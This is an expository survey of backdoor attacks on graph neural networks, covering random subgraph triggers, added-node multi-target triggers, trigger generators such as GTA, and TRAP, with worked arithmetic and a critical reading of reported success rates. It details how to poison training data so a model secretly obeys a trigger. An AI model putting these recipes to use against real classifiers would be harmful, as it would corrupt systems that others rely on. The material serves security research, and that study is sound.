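# Backdoor triggers for graph neural networks: subgraph, motif and explanation-guided designs since 2021

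## Graph neural networks and what a backdoor in one is

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a social network, they are users and friendships. Researchers use GNNs to predict which compounds are toxic, which accounts are fake and which payments are fraudulent. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a GNN's training so that it outputs a label the attacker chose, called the target label, whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner may never notice the backdoor.

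The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that labelled stop signs as speed limits when they carried a small sticker, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) and *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to graphs, both using a small subgraph as the trigger. An image trigger can always go in the same place, such as the bottom right corner, but a graph has no equivalent position. The graphs that one model handles can also differ in size, so an attacker needs a new way to define the trigger and choose where to put it.

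### From a graph to a prediction

The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) uses the standard notation. A graph $G$ has a set $V$ of $n$ nodes and a set $E$ of edges. Its adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers per node, which might represent an atom's element or the words in a scientific paper. When a dataset has no features, researchers often derive them from the graph's structure. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, for example, used each node's degree, the number of edges that end at it.

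A GNN works in rounds, or layers. In each round every node gathers its neighbours' vectors, boils them down to one vector and combines that with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round $k$ for a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ as

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big).$$

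The starting vector $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's row of features. This scheme is called message passing. After one round, a node's vector reflects its immediate neighbours, and after $k$ rounds it reflects everything within $k$ steps, or hops.

Architectures differ mostly in how they aggregate. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the vectors of a node and its neighbours. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues introduced, adds them up:

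$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

Here MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that the designer fixes or that is learned in training. More elaborate schemes exist, but according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), none has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

What happens after the last round depends on the task. In node classification the model predicts a label for each node of one large graph, such as the subject of each paper in a citation network, and it works from that node's final vector. In graph classification it predicts one label for a whole graph, so it first needs a single vector for the graph. A readout function supplies it by pooling the final vectors of all the nodes, for instance by adding them:

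$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\big(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\}\big).$$

The same data can be used for node classification or graph classification. Xi and colleagues build one graph whose 5,664 nodes are Bitcoin transactions, and classify the nodes. Zhang, Jia and colleagues build a small graph for each of 658 labelled transactions, made up of that transaction and the transactions linked to it by a flow of Bitcoin. They then classify these graphs, which average 11.5 nodes.

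How far a trigger's influence reaches depends on the task. In graph classification, a sum readout includes every node, so a trigger anywhere in the graph contributes to the prediction. In node classification, a model with $K$ layers spreads influence at most $K$ hops, so Xi and colleagues target only the nodes within $K$ hops of the trigger.

### The backdoor objective

Write $\Phi_o$ for a clean model, $\Phi$ for the backdoored one, $g_t$ for the trigger and $y_t$ for the target label. Xi and colleagues also define a mixing function $m(G; g_t)$, which returns the graph $G$ with the trigger blended into it. In the slightly simplified form that Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, use, the attacker wants, for any graph $G$,

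$$\Phi(m(G; g_t)) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Phi(G) = \Phi_o(G).$$

The left-hand equation defines effectiveness, which means that the backdoored model assigns the target label to a graph with the trigger. The right-hand equation defines evasiveness, which means that the backdoored model agrees with the clean model on a clean graph. For node classification, Xu, Xue and Picek use the same two equations but replace the graph with a node and the added subgraph with an altered feature vector.

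Definitions of evasiveness differ in strictness. The equation requires the backdoored model to match the clean model even where the clean model is wrong. Yang and colleagues instead require the correct label on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues require only that accuracy on the user's validation data stay above the level at which the user would reject the model. Experiments usually report the change in overall accuracy, which is a much weaker test than the equation because two models that each classify 90 of 100 graphs correctly can still disagree on as many as 20.

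An attacker usually reaches these goals through data poisoning, which means putting the trigger into some training examples and leaving the victim to train on them. Gu and colleagues also consider a malicious contractor who runs the whole training procedure. Xi and colleagues consider a pre-trained model whose weights the attacker has altered before a user downloads it.

Unlike a backdoor attack, an adversarial attack does not interfere with training. The attacker alters an input to an honestly trained model at test time until the prediction changes. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas an attacker deliberately plants a backdoor. An adversarial change also normally fits only one input. Zhang, Jia and colleagues point out that in graph classification the attacker has to optimise a different change for each test graph, with limited success if the model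 is unknown. Interference with training is the more reliable distinction, because some adversarial changes, called universal perturbations, fool a model on many different images, and Xi and colleagues compute a new backdoor trigger for every graph.

Ordinary poisoning interferes with training but involves no trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model for everyone from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on a few chosen samples. Neither requires the attacker to alter an input later. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. That description fits at least one graph attack poorly. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) changes only the training labels, and its trigger is a combination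 of feature values that some nodes already have.

### A worked example

A graph of six nodes joined in a row has five edges. In this example, every node has the single feature 1. In one round, each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, which is the GIN rule with $\epsilon = 0$ and without the small neural network. The two end nodes get 2 and the four inner nodes get 3, so a sum readout gives 16. This total equals $6 + 2 \times 5$ because every node contributes 1 for itself and every edge contributes 2, once at each end.

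We now add a trigger by replacing the three edges among the first four nodes with all six possible ones. The node values become 4, 4, 4, 5, 3 and 2, and the readout gives $6 + 2 \times 8 = 22$.

Suppose the attacker makes this change in a share of the training graphs and gives them all the target label. A cut-off at 20 is then a simple rule that fits the altered graphs, and training readily finds such rules. A second round of summing widens the gap, with totals of 44 for the path and 86 for the graph with the trigger.

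A single round is still a crude detector because it only counts nodes and edges. A path of eight nodes with no trigger also scores $8 + 2 \times 7 = 22$, so a model that relied on the cut-off would mislabel it and lose clean accuracy. After a second round, the path scores 62 and the trigger 86, so a deeper network can separate the two. Real GNNs also have trained weights and many numbers per node, which gives them more capacity to distinguish a trigger from an ordinary dense patch.

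The choice of aggregator also matters. If every feature is 1 and each node averages instead of summing, every value stays at 1 and the trigger changes nothing. Xu, Hu and colleagues prove that mean and max aggregation capture no structure when all features are identical. In their experiments on a two-class set of Reddit graphs with uninformative features, networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, while the basic GIN scored 92.4%. Using degrees as features makes the trigger detectable in the example, because the average degree rises from about 1.7 in the six-node path to 2.7 once the trigger is added.

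### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) measures effectiveness. It is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs from other classes that the backdoored model assigns to the target label. For $M$ test graphs $G_1, \dots, G_M$ whose true label is not $y_t$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(m(G_i; g_t)) = y_t\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the equation in it holds and 0 if not. Graphs of the target class stay out because a correct prediction on them would look like a success.

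An attack success rate means little without a baseline, since even a clean model misclassifies some graphs as the target label. Zhang, Jia and colleagues made this comparison on three datasets: Bitcoin (illicit or licit transactions), Twitter (fake or genuine users) and COLLAB (three fields of physics, predicted from a researcher's collaborations). They put the trigger into the training graphs, the test graphs, both or neither, and each time counted how many test graphs from other classes received the target label.

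| Where the trigger appears | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

On COLLAB, the trigger pushes 52% of the graphs into the target class even when the model has no backdoor, so the backdoor accounts for only 23 of the 75 percentage points. On Twitter, it accounts for 58 of 82. The paper attributes this to the trigger damaging the test graph, so that the clean model errs more often. In a two-class task, every error on these graphs counts as a success, and on COLLAB the errors lean towards the target label because it has the most training graphs.

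Clean accuracy drop, which measures evasiveness, is the clean model's accuracy on untouched test inputs minus the backdoored model's accuracy on the same inputs. In Zhang, Jia and colleagues' Bitcoin experiment, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.70, a difference of about seven of the 220 test graphs.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker alters, so comparing rates requires checking what each is a percentage of. Zhang, Jia and colleagues poison 5% of all training graphs by default, or about 22 graphs in the Bitcoin dataset. For node classification, Xu, Xue and Picek poison 15% of the labelled training nodes. Labelled training nodes make up a fifth of all nodes, so the attacker alters 3% of the graph's nodes (about 81 in Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers). Some papers report only a count. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang,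 Ma and Dai, 2026) gives results for 100, 200 and 300 poisoned nodes.

Attacks also differ in how they treat labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples from any class and changes their labels to the target label. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes an attacker who picks a small portion of the examples that already belong to the target class and adds the trigger only to those. This is easier for the attacker, who doesn't have to change any labels. Zhang, Ma and Dai argue that in many applications experts label the data and the owner keeps the labels in a protected system, and that altered labels make discovery more likely.

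A clean-label attack is also much harder to do well. Under dirty labels, the poisoned examples may have nothing in common with the target class except the trigger, so a model has to use the trigger to fit them. Under clean labels, the examples already look like their class, and the model can fit them without it. Zhang, Ma and Dai tested four existing attacks on the citation network PubMed with the labels left correct, after adapting three of them from dirty-label designs. With 100 poisoned nodes, the success rates ranged from 22.2%, for random subgraphs, to 71.1%. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed each rate by less than one percentage point.

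### Three choices in every design

Whoever designs an attack of this kind has to settle the trigger's shape, its position in the graph, and which training examples carry it.

A subgraph trigger's shape is described first by its size and density. A trigger of $t$ nodes has $t(t-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and its density is the share of those pairs that an edge joins, so a trigger with $e$ edges has density $\rho = 2e/(t(t-1))$. The trigger in the worked example has four nodes and density 1, while the stretch of path it replaced had density 0.5. Zhang, Jia and colleagues reject complete subgraphs like this one, although they are the obvious choice, because a defender can search for them where they rarely occur. The trigger's nodes may also need features. In node classification, *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) keeps these similar to the features of the attacked node,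 because linked nodes tend to resemble each other (homophily).

Position means which nodes of the host graph the trigger takes over, and it can matter even when the shape is fixed. In the path example, the complete four-node trigger gives a readout of 22 on nodes 1 to 4, where it overwrites three edges; 24 on nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6, where it overwrites two; and 26 on nodes 1, 3, 5 and 6, where it overwrites one. On Twitter, Zhang, Jia and colleagues got an ASR of 0.82 with randomly chosen nodes and 0.28 with densely connected ones. One reason may be that, as in the path example, a dense trigger changes little where the graph is already dense. But this does not fully explain their results, because on Bitcoin the densely connected nodes did slightly better than random ones (0.82 against 0.78), and on COLLAB the choice made almost no difference.

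The simplest way to choose the training examples is at random, from the whole training set or, under clean labels, from the target class. Zhang, Ma and Dai think this wastes a limited budget, because a typical member of the target class already gives the model everything it needs to predict the label. They train a clean model first and score each target-class node $v$ by

$$U(v) = \big(1 - p(y_t \mid v)\big) - \sum_{j} p(y_j \mid v)\log p(y_j \mid v),$$

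where $p(y_j \mid v)$ is the probability that the clean model gives to class $j$. The score is high when the model doubts that the node belongs to the target class and has no firm alternative either. The trigger then goes to the highest-scoring nodes, where it has the least competition from the node's own features and neighbours.

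## Random subgraphs as triggers

Zhang, Jia and colleagues designed an attack on graph classification in which the attacker randomly chooses the trigger's shape, its position and which training graphs to alter. They released it as a preprint in June 2020 and published it in June 2021, and later researchers often use it as a baseline for more elaborate designs. The attacker only needs to be able to alter some training graphs and their labels, which is plausible where outside users supply the data. The attacker doesn't need to train a model or know which GNN the victim will train.

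### How the attack works

The attack has four parameters: the trigger's size $t$, its density $\rho$, the synthesis method (the random procedure that draws its edges) and the poisoning rate. The attacker generates one subgraph and uses it as the trigger throughout. In each training graph to be poisoned, they pick $t$ nodes at random, match them at random to the trigger's nodes and replace all edges among the picked nodes with the trigger's edges. The picked nodes keep their edges to the rest of the graph. The attacker then gives the graph the target label. At test time, they make the same replacement in a graph of their own.

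Zhang and colleagues set the trigger size to 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, rounded up, and the density to 0.8. Twitter graphs average 63.1 nodes, so the trigger has 13 nodes and about 62 of the 78 possible edges. COLLAB's graphs are a little larger, which gives a trigger of 15 nodes and about 84 edges.

The graphs that receive these triggers are also dense. In an average Twitter graph, 52% of node pairs have an edge, so 78 pairs picked at random already contain about 41 edges. Replacing those edges with the trigger's adds an edge to about 30 pairs and removes one from about 8, so the attack changes roughly 38 of the graph's approximately 1,950 node pairs, or 2%.

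The same rule works less well on Bitcoin. Those graphs average 11.5 nodes, so the trigger has only 3 nodes and 3 possible edges. If each edge is included with probability 0.8, the trigger is a triangle about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). A triangle is a complete subgraph, which Zhang and colleagues reject as too easy to find. Their main aim is a pattern that clean graphs lack, so that the model readily links it to the target label. A triangle doesn't meet that aim, because each Bitcoin graph centres on one transaction, and any edge between two of that transaction's neighbours closes a triangle.

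On the Twitter dataset, the default poisoning rate of 5% amounts to about 49 training graphs. The attacker samples them from every class, so about half already have the target label. Only around 25 fake accounts are labeled "genuine" in the training data.

### Three ways to draw the subgraph

The default synthesis method is the Erdős-Rényi model, which connects each pair of nodes independently with probability $p$. Setting $p = \rho$ gives the desired density on average, though a single draw can be denser or sparser.

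Zhang and colleagues compare it with two models that network scientists devised to imitate real networks. The small-world model starts with a ring in which each node has edges to its $k$ nearest neighbours, then, with a fixed probability, rewires each edge by moving one end to a random node. When the probability is low, the graph has tight neighbourhoods and short paths between distant nodes, as in many social networks. They set $k = \lceil (t-1)\rho \rceil$ and a rewiring probability of 0.8.

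The preferential-attachment model imitates networks with a few highly connected hubs. It starts with $k$ unconnected nodes and adds the others one at a time. Each newcomer gets edges to $k$ existing nodes, with a preference for those that already have many. The finished subgraph has $k(t-k)$ edges. Setting this equal to the desired number, $\rho t(t-1)/2$, and solving for $k$ gives the paper's formula:

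$$k = \left\lceil \frac{t - \sqrt{t^2 - 2t(t-1)\rho}}{2} \right\rceil.$$

The square root is real only if $\rho \le t/(2(t-1))$, which is about 0.54 for 13 nodes. So preferential attachment can't reach the default density of 0.8, and the paper compares the three methods at 0.4.

Erdős-Rényi triggers had the highest attack success rate on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other two methods produce subgraphs too similar to those in clean graphs, which makes them harder to associate with the target label. This explanation fits the aim of a unique trigger, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The small-world triggers used a rewiring probability of 0.8, which destroys most of the tight neighbourhoods that make such graphs distinctive. The triggers also differ in density. With 13 nodes, rounding up gives $k = 4$ under preferential attachment and so 36 edges, while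 Erdős-Rényi averages 31.

The explanation cannot hold on Bitcoin, where the triggers have three nodes. At that size, preferential attachment always produces a path with two edges, which is too small to have hubs. Three-node triggers can differ only in their number of edges, so the advantage of Erdős-Rényi on Bitcoin must come from the edge count or from chance.

### Attack success against the controls

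The success rates given earlier (0.78 on Bitcoin, 0.82 on Twitter and 0.75 on COLLAB) are for a GIN with the default settings. If we subtract the clean model's errors on graphs with the trigger, the backdoor accounts for most of the success only on Twitter. On Bitcoin, it accounts for 27 of the 78 percentage points. The Bitcoin result is also the least certain, because it comes from 110 test graphs, compared with 245 for Twitter and 866 for COLLAB.

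In the control that trained on poisoned graphs and tested on clean ones, the backdoored model classified 28% of fake Twitter accounts as genuine, compared with 19% for the clean model. The poisoned training data probably contributes to this, because a fake account relabelled as genuine still looks mostly like a fake account. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, because half of the test accounts are genuine and a bias towards "genuine" doesn't hurt accuracy on those.

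Larger triggers, denser triggers and higher poisoning rates all raise the attack's success rate. On Twitter, a trigger 30% of the average graph size, with 19 nodes and about 137 edges, reached a success rate of 0.90. The default trigger has less than half as many edges.

The choice of GNN made little difference. On Twitter, the success rate was 0.82 for GIN, 0.81 for SAGPool and 0.84 for HGP-SL, with accuracy losses of 0.01 to 0.03. SAGPool and HGP-SL shrink the graph between layers by discarding nodes with low scores, but evidently they don't discard enough of the trigger to stop the attack. On most datasets, placing the trigger at random worked about as well as, or better than, choosing its position by node degree.

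*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) tested random triggers more broadly, using all three synthesis methods and the same edge replacement on six datasets, which included molecules, proteins and networks of film actors. The mean success rate was 0.63 with 10% of the training graphs poisoned and 0.66 with 20%. Both averages are lower than Zhang and colleagues' results, even with more poisoning. This may be partly because some of the triggers were very weak, with only two nodes or an edge probability of 1%. A trigger with such a low edge probability has almost no edges, so inserting it mostly deletes edges from the host graph.

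### What the model learns to recognise

A test on the Twitter dataset suggests that a subgraph trigger can work without the model memorising a particular pattern of edges. Zhang and colleagues drew a new Erdős-Rényi subgraph for every poisoned training graph and every test graph, keeping only the size and density setting constant. The success rate was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a fixed trigger, a difference of two or three test graphs.

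They suggest this is because the random triggers resemble each other and may even be isomorphic, meaning that they have the same shape if node names are ignored. But exact repeats would be very rare in the Twitter experiment, because there are more than 2.7 million different shapes with 13 nodes and exactly 62 edges, and the experiment needed only about 300 triggers. The model more likely responds to what the triggers have in common, an unusually dense patch of about 13 nodes.

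The way the attack inserts the trigger makes its exact pattern hard to learn. In an average Twitter graph, each trigger node has about 10 edges inside the trigger and about 26 to the rest of the graph. A GNN sums or averages over all these edges, so those to the host graph largely obscure the trigger's pattern. These outside edges also differ from graph to graph because the attack places the trigger at random.

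Zhang and colleagues fixed the trigger density at 0.3 and randomly deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their average density from 0.5 down to 0.1. The attack generally worked better on sparser graphs, but its success rate dipped when the graph density was also 0.3. They argue that the trigger is harder to distinguish from ordinary parts of the graph when the two densities match.

A 13-node trigger with density 0.3 has about 23 edges. In a graph with density 0.1, it replaces about 8 edges, so the graph gains 16, or 8% of its total. In a graph with density 0.5, it replaces 39, so the graph loses 16, or less than 2% of its total. In a graph with density 0.3, the number of edges stays the same on average, so the model can detect the trigger only from how its edges are arranged. This pattern matches both the general trend and the dip, which suggests that the backdoor relies partly on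 a change in the number of edges.

### Replacing edges or adding nodes

An attacker can add the trigger as new nodes instead of overwriting part of the host graph. In *BadImplant* (January 2026), Khan, Miah and Bi attach the trigger to a random node of the host graph by a single edge and leave all the original edges in place. They call this "injection", a word that Zhang and colleagues use for replacement. The earlier *Link-Backdoor* (2022) also builds its triggers from added nodes, to attack models that predict whether an edge joins two nodes.

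In the six-node path from the worked example, the trigger's position matters more when the trigger replaces existing edges than when the attacker adds it as new nodes. When the complete four-node trigger replaces edges in the path, the readout after one round is 22, 24 or 26 for the three positions considered there. If the attacker adds the trigger as four new nodes with one connecting edge, the graph has 10 nodes and 12 edges, so the readout is $10 + 2 \times 12 = 34$ wherever the trigger attaches. After a second round, the readout is 86, 100 or 120 with replacement and 122 or 124 with addition. An added trigger has almost the same effect in every position because nearly all the edges of its nodes stay inside the trigger.

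Khan and colleagues use this stability to plant several triggers in one model, each with its own target label. They generate each trigger with the Erdős-Rényi model and poison 5% of the training graphs in every class except that trigger's target class. They describe the attack as the first with multiple targets for graph classification. For node classification, *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) had already linked different values of a trigger to different labels, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also attacked several categories at once in *Attack by Yourself*.

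The main experiment uses three triggers and compares adding nodes with replacing edges. MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) are image datasets converted into graphs, with a node for each patch of similar pixels. ENZYMES contains protein structures, and the two Reddit datasets contain online discussions. The table shows each trigger's success rate and the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

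| Dataset | Replacement: success rates (%) | Replacement: accuracy loss | Added nodes: success rates (%) | Added nodes: accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5, 21.9, 78.1 | 72.5 | 99.8, 99.9, 99.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3, 99.0, 99.5 | 0.9 | 100.0, 99.9, 99.9 | 0.8 |
| ENZYMES | 19.8, 14.0, 75.5 | 34.2 | 93.1, 89.0, 94.1 | 3.3 |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 58.5, 87.0, 57.1 | 0.9 | 99.6, 98.8, 98.7 | 0.5 |
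| Reddit-Multi-5k | 64.0, 82.3, 37.4 | 0.1 | 98.9, 99.3, 96.4 | 0.3 |

Khan and colleagues measure success over the whole test set, including graphs that already belong to the target class, which inflates the results slightly. Their lowest rate for added nodes is 89.0%, on ENZYMES. Even if every target-class graph counted as a success, excluding those graphs would lower the rate only to about 87%.

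The paper has no clean-model control, but its use of three target labels partly makes up for this. If a model could not tell the triggers apart, it would give a graph the same label whichever trigger it carried, and the three success rates could total at most about 100%. With replacement, they total 102% on MNIST and 109% on ENZYMES, so the model barely distinguished the triggers. With added nodes, they total close to 300% on four of the five datasets, and general damage to the test graphs could hardly produce three different labels so reliably.

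Khan and colleagues attribute the failure of replacement to interference between the triggers and distortion of the host graphs. The random-trigger result on Twitter suggests a more specific reason, which is that replacement may mainly train a model to recognise a trigger's size and density, making it hard for it to distinguish three triggers that share both. Neither explanation accounts for CIFAR-10, where replacement exceeded 99% for every trigger, or for the collapse in clean accuracy on MNIST, from 90.6% to 18.1%. The experiments start at three targets, so they don't establish that adding nodes works better than replacement with a single trigger.

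Node features complicate the comparison further. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ENZYMES, the new nodes have random feature values, which the model can learn in addition to the edges. On CIFAR-10 at a trigger density of 100%, all three triggers are the same complete subgraph, yet each reached its own target label 99.9% of the time, so the model can only have distinguished them by their features. Changing the density from 20% to 100% also made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, and neither did using up to five connecting edges instead of one.

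The Reddit datasets are a better test of structure because they have no node features, so each node's degree serves as its feature. On Reddit-Multi-12k, density mattered a great deal, and the best value depended on the trigger's size. Triggers with 5% as many nodes as the average graph worked best at densities of 10% to 20%, while those with 20% as many worked best at 2% to 10%. In both ranges, a trigger node has about two to eight neighbours within the trigger. Very dense triggers are a poor choice for attacks with several targets because they all approach the same complete subgraph.

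The attack worked on all four architectures that Khan and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10: GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT). Every trigger had a success rate above 99.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.8 points. With ten triggers, one targeting each class, the mean success rate was still 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points from an already low 52.6%.

The attack poisons more of the training set than its nominal 5% rate suggests, because that rate applies per class and per trigger. Each trigger uses 5% of the graphs in nine of the ten classes, or about 4.5% of the training set, so three triggers need about 13.5% and ten need about 45%. Zhang and colleagues' 5%, by contrast, refers to the whole training set. With three targets, however, a rate of 1% per class and trigger was enough to keep every success rate on CIFAR-10 above 99.7%.

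A trigger made of added nodes preserves the original edges but can still be large. On Reddit-Multi-12k, the default trigger has about 39 nodes and 150 edges, while an average host graph has 391 nodes and 457 edges. The attack thus increases the number of edges by about a third, and all but one of the new edges are within a single cluster.

Whether an attacker can make such changes depends on what the graph represents. In a social network, an attacker who controls fake accounts can add them and connect them as they like. Replacing edges among randomly chosen contacts is harder, because it means creating and deleting relationships between other people. In a molecule, both methods produce a different compound, which may not be chemically possible. In an image graph, the nodes come from the picture, so an attacker who can submit only pictures cannot directly add the trigger.

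## Triggers generated for each input graph

A fixed trigger can be too large for one graph and too small for another. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (Yang, De Vel and colleagues, 2022) used five-node triggers on several datasets. The graphs in Fingerprint, which come from images of fingerprints, have 8.9 nodes on average, so the trigger takes up more than half of a typical graph. In WinMal, whose graphs record the function calls of Windows programs, the average is 782 nodes and the trigger takes up less than 1%. A trigger's density can also suit one graph but not another. Eight edges among five nodes would stand out in a molecule, where few atoms have more than four bonds, but not in a graph of researchers who often work together.

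A trigger's effect would depend on the edges and features already in each graph, even if an attacker scaled the trigger to the graph's size. *Graph Backdoor*, by Xi, Pang, Ji and Wang, presents the Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA), which trains a neural network called a trigger generator to take the part of a graph that the trigger will replace and output a trigger for that part.

### How GTA builds and places a trigger

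The trigger $g_t$ replaces a subgraph $g$ that has the same number of nodes. The generator determines the features of the trigger's nodes and which edges connect them.

The generator first computes a vector $z_i$, called an encoding, for each node $i$ in $g$. Xi and colleagues use an attention network that combines the node's own features with information from its neighbours, giving more weight to more relevant neighbours.

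The generator then compares the encodings of every pair of nodes. It multiplies each by a trained matrix $W_c$ and adds an edge if the cosine of the angle between the results is at least 0.5:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{(W_c z_i)^\top (W_c z_j)}{\|W_c z_i\|\,\|W_c z_j\|} \ge \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

Two trigger nodes are connected if the cosine between their transformed encodings is at least 0.5, which means an angle of at most 60 degrees. Suppose three nodes have the encodings $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and $W_c$ leaves them unchanged. The cosines are 0.71 for the first two nodes, 0.71 for the last two and 0 for the first and third, so the trigger is a path with two edges. If training changes $W_c$ so that it halves the second coordinate, the cosine for the last two nodes falls to 0.45 and their edge disappears. With $W_c$ fixed, three nodes with other encodings could form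 a triangle or have no edges.

A second trained layer produces the new features, $\tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$, where $W_f$ and $b_f$ are its weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. *MDTD* (2023), a paper on detecting backdoors, calls these two parts the topology generator and the feature generator.

The mixing function $m(G; g_t)$ finds the subgraph of the host graph most similar to the trigger and replaces it with the trigger, keeping the edges to the rest of the graph. It chooses the most similar subgraph to change the host graph as little as possible. The search extends VF2, a standard algorithm for finding one graph inside another. VF2 matches the trigger's nodes to host nodes one at a time and backtracks when a partial match cannot lead to a good result.

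Generating a trigger and choosing the subgraph it replaces depend on each other. The generator needs that subgraph as input, and the mixing function needs a trigger before it can search for the subgraph. GTA therefore starts from a random subgraph in each graph and alternates between the two steps.

### Training the generator and the model together

The attacker can judge a trigger only on a model that has trained with it, and that model changes whenever the trigger does. Xi and colleagues write this as a two-level optimisation problem:

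$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t}\; \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t),\, g_t\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta,\, g_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The lower-level problem, on the right, is to train a model for a given trigger. The upper-level problem, on the left, is to find the trigger that works best on the resulting model.

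Both losses compare embeddings, the vectors that the GNN computes before a classifier turns them into labels. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ measures the distance between the embeddings of trigger-carrying graphs from other classes and those of clean graphs from the target class. The loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ trains the model to keep its embeddings of clean graphs close to those of the original clean model. Neither loss depends on a particular classifier, so the attacker can release the GNN without knowing which classifier a user will add.

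An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate trigger. GTA approximates it by repeating three steps:

1. Update the model's weights by a small step that lowers $\ell_{\text{ret}}$.
2. Update the generator's weights $\omega$ by a small step that lowers $\ell_{\text{atk}}$, measured on the model as it would be after one more training step.
3. Search each graph again for the subgraph most similar to its new trigger.

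In symbols, the second step is

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \eta\, \nabla_\omega\, \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta - \xi \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t),\; g_t\big),$$

where $\eta$ and $\xi$ are step sizes. Looking one step ahead lets the generator take account of how the model will respond to the trigger. The running estimate of the model gradually drifts away from a fully trained one, so Xi and colleagues replace it at intervals with a model trained to completion on the current triggers.

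When training ends, the attacker has a backdoored model and a generator. To attack a new graph, they run the generator and the mixing function on it, without further training.

### Does fitting the trigger help?

Xi and colleagues tested GTA on graph classification (fingerprints, Windows programs and molecules) and node classification (Bitcoin transactions and Facebook pages). Two later papers compared GTA with a fixed subgraph on graph classification, which gives a better idea of what fitting the trigger to each graph adds.

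Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, compared the attacks on datasets of molecules (AIDS), proteins (PROTEINS) and fingerprints. They assumed the attacker could access only 1% of each dataset, or about 20, 11 and 17 graphs respectively. They also ran a version of GTA that optimises only the trigger's edges. The table shows the range of success rates across the GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE architectures.

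| Attack | AIDS (%) | PROTEINS (%) | Fingerprint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subgraph | 98–100 | 98 | 94–96 |
| GTA, edges only | 48–62 | 77–82 | 82–84 |
| GTA, edges and features | 99 | 98–100 | 98–100 |

The fixed subgraph does almost as well as the full GTA. Dong and colleagues put the trigger into a quarter of the test graphs, which is 100 graphs for AIDS, 56 for PROTEINS and 83 for Fingerprint. At these sizes, the results of the two attacks never differ by more than one graph on AIDS and PROTEINS, while GTA leads by two or three graphs on Fingerprint.

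The edges-only version is far worse, and on AIDS it also lowers clean accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that changing a trigger's edges isn't enough, but the fixed subgraph also changes only edges and succeeds at least 98% of the time on AIDS. A better explanation is that edges fitted to each graph are hard to learn without help from the features. The generator may produce shapes that vary too much or are too similar to what they replace.

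These success rates may also be inflated. Dong and colleagues do not say whether they excluded graphs that already belonged to the target class, which makes up 60% of PROTEINS. They also do not test the altered graphs on a clean model.

### TRAP: edge changes with no common shape

In the Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack (TRAP) by Yang, De Vel and colleagues, the trigger for each graph is a few added or deleted edges, which can be anywhere in the graph and need not form a subgraph. The attacker poisons the data without access to the victim's model, choosing the edges with their own stand-in (surrogate) model instead of a trigger generator.

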